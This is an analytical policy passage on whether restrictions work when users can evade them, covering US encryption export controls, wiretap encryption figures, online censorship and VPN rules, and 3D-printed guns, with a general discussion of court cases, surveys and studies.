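The day after Gore's announcement, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Reinhold's *Strong Cryptography* (1999), which compared the controls to King Canute ordering back the tide. Reinhold called on the government to "recognize the inevitability of strong, nonrecoverable cryptography", meaning encryption without a spare key for the police. Zimmermann had used a similar image in 1996, when he told Congress that stopping encryption was like trying to "legislate the tides and the weather".

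Reinhold's main evidence was a list of websites that offered strong encryption or links to it. Reinhold argued that an export rule would not stop drug dealers, who already ran private airlines and bribed judges, from getting widely available software. This was correct as a claim about access. But Reinhold also blamed the controls for delaying electronic commerce and for leading the makers of mass-market software to ignore security, until "every sector of American society is wide open to insider espionage". If that is even roughly right, the controls had an enormous effect, though mostly on people the government did not want to spy on.

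Other opponents relied on counts of foreign products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. The researchers posted requests to mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web to update a list that the company Trusted Information Systems had started in 1993. At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

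Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), when American and British politicians were again discussing compulsory police access. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 600 entries came from readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter, and the rest from app stores, Wikipedia lists and web searches. They called their total a lower bound and were sure they could find dozens more. Since neither survey was complete, the drop from 805 foreign products in the earlier survey to 546 doesn't mean that foreign supply shrank.

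Schneier and colleagues conclude from the 1999 survey that the controls "did nothing to reduce" the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of products can't show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. There might have been fewer foreign products without them, since the rules kept American competitors out of the market.

More importantly, a count measures availability, not use. A program with ten users counts the same as one with ten million, and some entries may have had no users. According to the National Research Council, Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all the products on its list in 1996 but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. When the council's committee read some of the brochures, it found a British product that accepted a one-character key and another whose makers recommended a single master key for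 a whole organisation. The committee did not think similar American products were any better, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average.

Market shares are better evidence, and the 1999 survey includes a few. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, had about half of the European market for internet banking software by 1998. It got its start because German banks could get only versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers with weaker encryption. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that sent a 40-bit browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption. So foreign suppliers did fill the gap for banks, which knew what they needed and could pay for it. But Baltimore's program supplemented the American browser rather than replacing it.

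### One exportable version

Diffie and Landau judged that, over a fifty-year period, the export controls "succeeded for forty of those years." Their verdict carries some weight because neither liked the policy. Diffie, who helped invent public-key cryptography, had testified to Congress against Clipper. They also think the controls reduced the use of encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it.

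They explain this by how companies sold software. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so a product that it couldn't export lost half its market. It could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Writing the second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining it was expensive, and the two versions had to work together. Foreign customers could also tell from the stronger domestic version that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore made one version, weak enough to export, and sold it everywhere.

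Customers put up with this because encryption was a small part of what they were buying. A company seldom chose a database or an operating system for its cipher, so a foreign rival needed a better product, not just better encryption, to win that customer. Foreign companies could easily supply the cipher, but for a long time they could not supply the popular products that contained it. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose software with encryption from any maker outside the United States.

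Even when Americans could legally get strong encryption, most didn't, because it took a little more effort. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in North American shops and offered a 40-bit version as a download. The National Research Council found that the weaker version was far more common even in the United States, because downloading was much more convenient. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module that American buyers could replace with a stronger one, and the council expected many of them not to bother.

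The figure of forty years still overstates the controls' success, because for most of that time hardly any private customers wanted encryption. The National Research Council thought the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on worldwide use, but it noted that few Americans used encryption either, and it could not separate the effect of the rules from indifference. The United States was also a poor comparison, because the controls had weakened products there too. The controls were no use against major powers, which made their own ciphers. They worked best on businesses and ordinary users who cared a little about security but not enough to go looking for it.

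### Why the controls ended

The web made many more people care about encryption. Most companies had treated it as optional, but shops needed it once they wanted customers to type credit card numbers into a browser. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, of the sort that browsers sent to Netscape's own online shop, in eight days. Anyone planning to sell online could see that exportable encryption was too weak.

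The export licensing system assumed that an identifiable manufacturer finished a product and then shipped it. Diffie and Landau argue that this made little sense for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, when it was written by loose groups of volunteers in many countries. If an American open-source operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it much more easily than they could to a commercial system whose code was secret.

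Foreign governments mattered as well. During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export rules, and even in 1996 every major producer of commercial encryption had at least some export controls. In December 1998 American negotiators persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the Cold War system, to lift export controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits and control those with longer keys. But each government decided how to apply the agreement. Then reports about Echelon, an interception network run by the United States and other English-speaking countries, led many Europeans to conclude that the Americans were spying on their companies. Germany announced in June 1999 that it would support exports of strong encryption. A year later the European Union ended its export controls among its members and close trading partners,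 and the United States followed within weeks.

Foreign availability therefore depended on policy as well as knowledge. German engineers could have written strong encryption at any time in the 1990s, but the German government decided whether they could sell it freely abroad. American diplomats had some influence over that decision at first, but later lost it.

The courts, Congress and the government's own needs added to the pressure. After Bernstein's victories, officials feared that the Supreme Court would strike down controls on source code. Military buyers wanted cheap commercial software with good security, which companies had little reason to make while they couldn't export it. The counts of foreign products probably mattered less than opponents of the controls hoped, except as something to cite in arguments. Trusted Information Systems had reported 450 foreign products to the National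 Research Council's committee by 1995, yet the main controls lasted almost five more years.

### What the controls cost

Industry groups emphasised lost sales. Kehl and colleagues report that the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The government abandoned most of the controls less than two years later, so nobody could test the projection.

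A clearer harm from the export rules appeared in 2015. The rules of 1992 had also limited the public keys that set up an encrypted connection, usually to 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones for the same security.) Programmers added "export-grade" settings to comply, and many web servers kept them after the limit ended in 2000 so that old browsers would still work. Their operators then forgot about them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker positioned between a browser and a website trick both into using a 512-bit key, then break the key within hours on about $100 worth of rented computing. Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of setting up keys, which affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

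The benefit of the controls was whatever the NSA learned in the meantime from messages that people would otherwise have encrypted. Outsiders can't put a value on that, so the cost claim remains unsettled. The National Research Council's committee, most of whose members had seen classified material, judged that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. But it recommended relaxing the controls step by step rather than abolishing them.

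### Encryption by default

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes the number of police wiretaps that encounter encryption. The figures below come from its *Wiretap Report 2015* and *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps authorised | 4,148 | 1,735 |
| Wiretaps that met encryption | 13 | 525 |
| Of these, wiretaps police could not read | 11 | 486 |
| Wiretaps with no prosecutor's report | 1,369 | 329 |

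The 2015 figures weaken Reinhold's argument about drug dealers. PGP had been free to anyone for 24 years, and nearly four-fifths of that year's wiretap applications concerned drugs, yet encryption turned up in about 0.3% of wiretaps. Most criminals whose phones the police tapped seem not to have used strong encryption, though they could easily get it. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* used the same figures against officials who warned that the police were losing access to evidence.

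Those warnings look more accurate now. State wiretaps that encountered encryption rose from 7 in 2015 to 57 in 2016, according to the U.S. Courts. The combined state and federal total reached 472 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025), and by 2025, 30% of wiretaps encountered encryption. Strong encryption was no easier to obtain than before, but people now got it by default. In the 1990s, most people had poor encryption because the defaults were weak. Apple and Google announced in 2014 that they would encrypt phones by default, and in April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo, for its billion users.

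The data have large gaps. Prosecutors sent no report for a third of the wiretaps in 2015 and about a fifth in 2025. If none of those cases is in the encryption counts, the true shares could be nearer 0.5% and 37%. The 2025 figures also omit reports that failed the office's quality checks. Neither year's figures include foreign intelligence surveillance or locked phones that police had seized, as Motherboard pointed out in 2016. Police may also have stopped applying for wiretaps they expect to be useless, which would hide part of the problem.

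Encryption may not explain the 58% fall in wiretaps over the decade. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which had the largest drop in 2025, said it had cleared a backlog of old cases the year before. Investigators also reported more arrests from wiretaps in 2025 (5,633) than in 2015 (4,448). The figures don't show how much of each wiretap was unreadable, and a suspect whose messages are encrypted may still make ordinary phone calls.

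### Phones, companies and scanning

Governments have mostly stopped trying to keep encryption from spreading and instead look for ways round it, usually through a company. A 1994 US law requires telephone companies to build in a way to wiretap calls, but they don't have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless they hold the key. Many email and cloud companies hold keys and will decrypt files when a court orders it. Police can also obtain call records, which show who contacted whom, when, and through which phone masts. Diffie and Landau think these patterns are often more useful against terrorists than the contents of calls.

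Schneier and colleagues predicted in 2016 that smart criminals would respond to compulsory police access by switching to foreign products. Thousands of criminals switched to specialist phones without being prompted by such a law. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging and had about 60,000 users when French and Dutch police broke into its system in 2020. The police sent the phones software that copied messages before they were encrypted. By June 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. In 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the messages as evidence in serious cases.

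The FBI secretly ran one supplier, ANOM, itself. Criminals in more than 100 countries bought some 12,000 ANOM phones, which sent the police a copy of every message, and in June 2021 the authorities announced over 800 arrests. Because these criminals had left ordinary products for specialist ones, the police could watch them all at once while harming few innocent users. The operations didn't show that police can do the same to everyone who uses WhatsApp or Signal, and each probably led some criminals to use ordinary apps instead.

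Governments have tried to change the apps that most people use by law. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to detect images of child abuse, including on encrypted services. In practice the app would have to scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Member governments argued for two more years, and in November 2025 they agreed on a negotiating position that would let companies continue to scan voluntarily but would not require it.

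Security researchers object that any access built for the police is also a weakness that others can exploit. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials from the US government, which had required those systems, advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

Britain went further than the EU. In January 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups that customers had protected with an optional form of end-to-end encryption. Apple refused. In February it withdrew the option from new British users, and it also challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. People in Britain could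 still encrypt their backups with other companies' software, including foreign software, but they had to find and install it themselves.

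## The internet and national borders: the premise that users will evade the rules

The premise that users will evade the rules assumes that most people who want something will make the effort to look for a way around rules that restrict it. Engineers, lawyers and politicians made this argument most forcefully in the 1990s about the internet, which carried words and pictures across borders without customs checks.

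### The claim in the 1990s

The best-known version of this premise is the remark that the net treats censorship as damage and routes around it. O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, traced it to a September 1993 book that credited John Gilmore, a programmer and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Gilmore explained in an interview (Giganews, *John Gilmore*, 2007) that he had first said it about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer copied messages from others. If a computer received messages from three others and one of them censored a message, it still arrived through the other two, just as it would if the first had lost power.

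This describes Usenet accurately, but it fits most internet users badly. Someone with a single internet provider has no second feed. If the provider blocks a page, that person has to notice, want the page enough to look for another route, and find one.

John Perry Barlow (1996) made the claim political in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, telling governments that they had no means of enforcement that internet users needed to fear. He named China, France, the United States and four other countries that were putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", and predicted that these would work only "for a small time". Near the end he conceded that users still consented to government "rule over our bodies". This was a large concession, because governments can arrest internet users and freeze the bank accounts that most of them have.

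The American lawyers Johnson and Post (1996) made the argument more carefully in *Law And Borders*. They wrote that efforts to control information at physical borders were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade. There was too much traffic to inspect, and a "determined seeker" of banned material could make a connection appear to come from another country. They also thought such control would be unfair. If Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could open it, Singapore could regulate American sites for the same reason, and every website would be subject to every country's laws.

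The point about determined seekers is an access claim. Johnson and Post used it to predict that filtering schemes would fail, which is an effect claim, but they did not estimate how many seekers were determined.

President Bill Clinton made the most quoted version of this claim while asking Congress to normalise trade with China. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) said that China had been trying to crack down on the internet and wished it good luck, saying that was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He expected the number of Chinese internet addresses to grow from 9 million to more than 20 million that year, and took the crackdown as proof of how much the internet threatened the status quo. He was right that use would grow, and China had more than 100 million internet users by 2005, but their internet access was heavily censored.

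### People and assets within reach

Jack Goldsmith, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the main legal reply in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He pointed out that online transactions take place between people in physical places. A government usually can't punish a foreign publisher with no staff or property in the country. But it can act against the people and equipment inside its borders that the publisher depends on, including internet providers, payment companies, sellers of hardware and software, and the users themselves.

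These measures leave gaps. Goldsmith replied that few regulations are perfect and that a rule "need not be perfect in this sense to be effective". It only has to make an activity hard or expensive enough to reduce it to a level the government can accept. He also noted that companies were lobbying hard against rules on gambling, encryption and digital goods, which suggested that governments could make these activities much harder or more expensive. The lobbying is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule can burden companies that obey it and barely affect people who evade it.

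The same limits on enforcement remove much of the worry about Singapore. Most people who publish online have no assets there and can ignore its laws. A large company with offices in many countries does have to obey many countries' laws, but multinational companies always have. Goldsmith argued only that regulation was feasible and legitimate, and took no position on whether any particular rule was a good idea.

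In 2006 he and Tim Wu, another law professor, developed the argument in the book *Who Controls the Internet?* Their main evidence was nine cases in which governments had got their way online, often through intermediaries, the firms that stand between a maker and a user. One case was an attempt to host data beyond the reach of any government on Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast. It failed partly because other companies would not work with businesses based there. Kerr (2007), in *Enforcing Law Online*, summarized the book's view of users who could get round limits on intermediaries as "most won't".

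Kerr agreed that the book had refuted the claim that law is powerless online, but thought its cases were favourable to its argument. He listed nine that pointed the other way, including spam, which made up about two-thirds of email, and online gambling, which took in some $6 billion from Americans although every state banned it. Another was the man who released the "Love Bug" virus from the Philippines in 2000, who was never charged because his country had no suitable law. In Kerr's view, success depends on whom a law targets, how much compliance it needs, what enforcement costs, and who is ahead technically at the time. Companies are easier to regulate than individuals, and the general public is easier than committed lawbreakers.

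### Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo

In April 2000 two French groups sued Yahoo, an American company, because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, which French law prohibited. In May a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo answered that this was technically impossible, so the judge appointed three experts, including Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers.

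According to the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), the experts started with internet addresses. About 87% of French home users connected through members of a trade association, and nearly 80% of the addresses those members assigned were recognisably French. Together, these figures imply that about 70% of French home users could be identified by address. Most of the exceptions came from multinational providers such as AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia. Two of the experts proposed asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, and estimated that this would raise the success rate to nearly 90%. To reach that rate, about two in three of the remaining visitors would have to answer truthfully. Cerf objected that people could lie and that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy.

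The judge was more impressed by what Yahoo already did. It showed French advertisements to visitors from France, so it had some way of recognising them. It also banned sales of human organs, drugs and live animals. Buyers had to give a delivery address, so Yahoo could stop a sale to France even if it had not already identified the buyer as being in France. On November 20 the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) for each day it failed to do so.

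Six weeks later Yahoo announced a worldwide ban on Nazi memorabilia in its auctions. Its spokesman denied that the ruling was the reason (BBC News, *Yahoo! bans Nazi sales*, 2001). Goldsmith and Wu attribute the ban to the threat to Yahoo's French assets. The timing favours their account, but the public record doesn't settle it. In 2006 three of the American appeal judges who heard Yahoo's challenge to the order thought it "extremely unlikely" that any court could enforce the French penalty in the United States, and described Yahoo's changes as voluntary, Out-Law News reported. King (2001), in *Nazi Items Remain at Yahoo! Auctions*, found more than 330 Nazi-related items still for sale after the ban began, including coins, stamps and copies of *Mein Kampf*. Yahoo had deliberately exempted some of them.

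Yahoo's worldwide ban also went further than the judge had asked. Critics of the ruling feared this outcome because it meant French law had changed what Americans could buy. But Yahoo could have chosen a narrower rule. Its rival eBay already barred sellers from shipping some of these items to France, Germany, Austria and Italy, and buyers there from bidding on them, according to CBS News (2001).

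The experts had warned that locating users might become harder as providers grew more international, but it became easier. By 2006 the best commercial services could identify a user's country with 99% accuracy, although a determined user could still fool them. Goldsmith pointed out in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth* that online shops had wanted the technology to advertise and set prices by country. Businesses therefore paid for much of the technology that governments later used to enforce borders online.

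### How China's filtering works

China went much further than France. A few state-controlled companies carry nearly all internet traffic between China and other countries, which gives the government a chokepoint. When someone tries to open a banned site, filtering equipment can return a false address, discard the traffic, or cut the connection once it detects a forbidden name. Users usually get around the filters with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a computer abroad. The filters also scan for VPN traffic and block the servers they find, so users have to keep changing services.

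The authorities can slow a site down instead of blocking it completely, so that pages take a long time to load or fail every few minutes. Google's services were unreliable in China for years before the government blocked them fully in 2014. Slowing a site helps the censor because users may blame the website and switch to a Chinese competitor without realising there was any censorship.

Inside the country, the government makes companies responsible for what their users post, so social networks protect their licences by employing their own censors to delete posts. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors let through a lot of criticism of officials and policies, but deleted posts that might help people to gather or protest, even when these supported the government. This pattern is narrower than the one Kerr described, in which users could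 not criticise the government.

Chinese police concentrate on activists, journalists and people who sell tools for getting around the internet filters. In 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang, who had run a VPN business, to five and a half years in prison. Ordinary people who use a VPN to read foreign websites have occasionally been fined, but the police leave most of them alone.

Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that this mixture works mainly through friction. Open threats take a lot of resources and draw attention to what the government wants to hide, while a small obstacle is enough to turn away people with only a mild interest. Roberts reports survey evidence from Chinese cities in which only a small minority said they got round the firewall. The others were more likely to say they had no reason to or didn't know how than to say they were afraid. Those who got round it tended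 to be richer, better educated and more interested in politics. The filters therefore separate the people most likely to organise opposition from the wider public they would need to reach.

Small obstacles stop working when they take away something people already use every day. China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found in 2018 that the block led millions of people to get VPNs, so Gilmore's remark was about right for these users. Many had shown no interest in politics and only wanted their photographs back, but the VPN also gave them access to other blocked sites. They joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and began to read banned political pages on Wikipedia.

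### Free access for students in Beijing

In a field experiment published in 2019 as *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether cost and inconvenience were all that kept people behind China's firewall from reading foreign news. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months from late 2015. They randomly assigned some students a free subscription to a tool for getting round the filters, and others the same subscription plus encouragement, during the first few months, to read foreign news. The encouragement included newsletters and quizzes that paid small rewards for answers found in outlets such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. A control group received neither.

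Nearly half of the students who got only the free tool never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Access alone had no detectable effect on how much politically sensitive information these students acquired.

The encouraged students, by contrast, began to read foreign news and continued after the rewards stopped. They knew more about events that Chinese media had censored, trusted their government less, and were more pessimistic about China's economy. They also passed a little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that, with demand so low and information spreading so slowly, the censorship could survive even if many citizens got free access.

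Fear probably wasn't the main reason the first group stayed away from foreign news, because the newsletters and quizzes did nothing to make reading it safer, yet the students who received them read much more. More likely, students who had grown up with censored news didn't know what they were missing or expect it to be worth their time. The result is more striking because students at good universities in the capital should be among the people most able and inclined to use such a tool, although the experiment doesn't show how older or less educated people would respond.

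Every student with the tool could evade the rules, but most did not, because they also had to install it, want blocked content and know where to find it. A few months of small rewards changed their lack of interest, and the loss of Instagram did the same for other people. A government that relies on friction therefore depends on people not becoming curious about what it blocks.

Kerr expected China's censorship to need near-complete compliance and to fail if millions of people could get round it. China now has more than a billion internet users, so if 3% of them use a VPN, over 30 million people do. The system has kept working for years despite evasion on roughly this scale.

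The Chinese case is strong evidence against the effect claim, but the controls are also repressive. The filters hide the army's killing of protesters in 1989 from people born since, and the courts imprison people for what they write. A free country should refuse to use some of the most effective ways of controlling information.

### VPN rules and age checks

Users usually evade the rules with a VPN, so governments have restricted VPNs, mostly through companies. China has required VPN providers to hold a licence since 2017, and Apple removed unlicensed VPN apps from its Chinese store that July. Russia banned VPN advertising in 2024, and Apple withdrew many VPN apps from its Russian store. In September 2025 Russia also began fining people who deliberately search for material on its list of extremist content. It made using a VPN to commit a crime an aggravating factor, but did not make VPN use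 an offence in itself. Banks and other businesses need VPNs for ordinary security, so a complete ban would harm them.

Democracies met the same problem when they required websites to check users' ages. In Britain, pornography sites had to do so from July 25, 2025, and figures from Ofcom, the regulator, suggest a mixed result. VPN apps immediately rose to the top of the download charts, and many commentators concluded that the law had failed. According to Ofcom, daily use of VPN apps more than doubled, to roughly 1.5 million people, then fell back by about a third by the autumn. Visits to pornography sites also fell by about a third, but viewing fell by less, because a British user with a VPN looks like a visitor from another country. The figures also don't show the ages of the people who started using VPNs, and adults who didn't want to show identification may account for much of the rise.

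American states had passed similar laws earlier. David Lang, Benjamin Listyg and colleagues studied their effect on Google searches in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). Searches for Pornhub, which had obeyed the laws or withdrawn from those states, fell by 51%. Searches for a large competitor that ignored the laws rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The percentages start from different bases, so they can't be added, and a search doesn't always lead to a visit. Still, many people seem to have needed no technical workaround, because another site would let them in without asking their age.

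Australia put the duty of enforcing its social media age limit on a handful of very large companies. From December 10, 2025, the main social networks had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and by mid-January 2026 they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Some of those were probably dormant or duplicates, and the count leaves out children who opened new accounts with a false age.

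## 3D-printed guns: the premise that anyone can make one at home

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, usually in plastic. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by the law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol whose parts were almost all printed. Wilson told the BBC that technology would let people have almost whatever they wanted, and that this was no longer up to politicians. After the Parkland school shooting in 2018, he told *Wired* that hopes for gun reform were pointless because anyone could download a gun.

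Some supporters of gun control came close to agreeing. Steve Israel, a Democratic congressman from New York, said that background checks would do little good if criminals could print guns at home. The Department of Homeland Security was more careful in an intelligence bulletin that Fox News reported that month. It warned that a ban on printed guns might deter people from making them but could not completely prevent it, and that the files would be as hard to control as pirated music. This is an access claim, and it leaves open how many people a ban would deter.

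### The fight over the files

Within days, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export of munitions data. The government had used the same export rules against encryption. Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times and put copies on The Pirate Bay. The company sued in 2015 and lost at first, but in 2018 the Trump administration agreed in a settlement to let it publish the files and to pay some of its costs.

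Hoffman (2020) described the affair in *The History of Code is Free Speech* as history repeating itself. Hoffman had helped get the printed source code of PGP out of the country in 1997, and later helped set up a website that posted gun files. But the encryption controls ended partly because online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and no comparable group of businesses needed printable guns.

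Several states sued to stop the settlement, and on July 31, 2018, the day before the planned release, a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication. In 2020 the administration moved export controls on most non-military guns to the Commerce Department, which has looser rules. Another Seattle federal judge kept the gun files out of this transfer until 2021, when an appeals court overruled him because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The Commerce Department still requires a licence to post files online that a machine can directly use to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism.

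In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence. The law changed how Defense Distributed shares its files. According to Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the company has published them online since 2020 but turns away visitors who are outside the United States or who are in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

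The company also argued that the law restricted speech, because all computer code is protected. An appeals court had earlier supported a similar view by comparing source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause, writing for three judges of the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026, replied that code, unlike a score, can make a machine do something. She used the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it.

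Under the ruling, whether code counts as speech depends on what it does, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The judges did not decide how this applies to gun files. They upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's case because it had listed its file types without explaining what each was for. Its co-plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. The complaint is partly fair, but the trial judge had told the plaintiffs what was missing and they chose not to add it. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

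Websites have also removed gun files. Hoffman's group took its files down after receiving a notice, which Hoffman calls fraudulent, in the name of New Jersey's attorney general. In 2023 two of the main gun-file sites settled a trademark lawsuit by removing designs that used the name or logo of Everytown, a gun control group. Gun laws had struggled to get files removed. In 2025 Thingiverse, a large library of printable designs, agreed to screen uploads after Manhattan's district attorney asked it to. As with songs, these removals could only make the files harder to come across by accident. Nobody seems to have measured whether they reduced how many guns people made.

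### From a file to a weapon

Someone who downloads a song can play it immediately, but a gun file is only a set of instructions for a 3D printer. Printers are now easy to get. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that some cost only a few hundred dollars, and that Bill Decker, the head of a 3D printing trade association, estimates the number worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. The other requirements for making a gun have also become easier to meet, but more slowly.

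Plastic doesn't withstand the pressure of a shot well. When police in New South Wales, Australia, printed and fired two Liberators in 2013, one burst. A dependable gun therefore needs metal parts where it takes the pressure, and its maker, who lacks a factory's inspectors and test equipment, has to fire it to find out whether it works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes restrictions on printers, says in *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer* that making a working gun with just a printer still takes some technical know-how, and that making many is slow and error-prone. The maker also needs ammunition, which a printer can't produce and many countries sell only to licence holders.

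Two developments made home manufacture more practical after 2013. The first was the sale in the United States of kits with a nearly finished frame. Federal law treats a gun's frame or receiver as the firearm and lets anyone buy most other parts without a background check, and for years a nearly finished frame did not legally count as a gun. One kit was so close to complete that, in the words of Justice Neil Gorsuch, an "ordinary person, using ordinary tools, can finish the frame in minutes". A printed frame serves the same purpose as the unfinished one, because the builder can buy the factory-made barrel and slide separately.

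This doesn't work nearly as well in countries that also restrict barrels and slides. Designers responded with hybrid guns, which combine printed parts with altered materials from a hardware shop. The best-known, the FGC-9, appeared in 2020. Its designer, who lived in Germany, wanted Europeans to be able to build it without regulated gun parts. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* reports that guns with a printed frame and factory metal parts are generally more reliable than other guns with printed parts, but can be harder to assemble where the sale of gun parts is banned. So a person in a country with strict gun laws usually has to do more work and ends up with a less reliable gun.

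### Counting ghost guns

Americans call a gun without a serial number a ghost gun, and officials call a gun made without a manufacturer's licence a "privately made firearm". The federal count covers privately made firearms from kits, printers and home workshops that police recovered and submitted to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). California publishes its own count of ghost guns that police recovered after a crime, suspected crime or illegal possession.

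| | United States | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | | 3 |
| 2017 | 1,600 | |
| 2021 | Over 19,000 | Nearly 11,000 |
| 2023 | Nearly 27,500 | About 8,400 |
| 2025 | | About 6,900 |

The federal figures for 2017 and 2021 are from Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025), and the 2023 figure is from Lieb. California's early figures are from the state Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026). The last two California figures are calculated from the falls since 2021, which *AB 2047* puts at 23% by 2023 and *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) puts at 37% by 2025.

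Recoveries also rise when police look harder for ghost guns. Guns without serial numbers are difficult to trace, so officers had little reason to submit them until ATF began asking for them, and some officers probably didn't recognise them. But better detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase. From 2019 to 2021, the number of crime guns recovered by California police rose 30% overall, while the number of ghost guns rose 592%.

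The federal report doesn't specify how many of the guns were printed. The legislator who introduced California's printer bill cited an Everytown finding that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. That rise was from just over 30 guns to a little over 300 across 20 cities. Even allowing for police departments that don't record how a gun was made, these small totals suggest that most ghost guns in those years came from kits.

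Even the most striking seizures can be weak evidence that people are printing guns at home. In early 2026, police in Santa Rosa, California, found three 3D printers and 167 guns, and the bill's author used the case to argue for controls on printers. But 150 of the guns had once had serial numbers, which had been obliterated, so most of these probably came from a factory. A San Jose case from the same month supports the argument better. Investigators found two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a teenager's bedroom. One skilled person with a workshop like this can supply people who lack the skill, but somebody still has to make each gun, which limits how many people one maker can supply.

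### Extremists in Europe and insurgents in Myanmar

Basra (2022), in *The Future is Now*, counted at least nine cases since 2019 in which extremists, terrorists or paramilitaries in Europe and Australia made or tried to make 3D-printed guns. *Printing Terror* later collected 35 incidents worldwide involving right-wing extremists. Some wanted a printed gun for its symbolism or to sell. Others already had ordinary guns and wanted more, or feared that buying one legally would alert the police. Avoiding the police is therefore a large part of why people print guns, which weakens the claim that gun laws have no effect.

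Printing is also one of several ways to get a gun. *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, by Pauwels and Herbach, examines 118 cases of right-wing extremists in Europe acquiring guns between 2019 and 2024. Besides printing guns, the extremists bought them legally or on the black market and stole them from soldiers and police. The deadliest early case was in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, when a gunman with homemade weapons, some with printed parts, tried to enter a synagogue. He killed two people nearby, but his guns jammed repeatedly.

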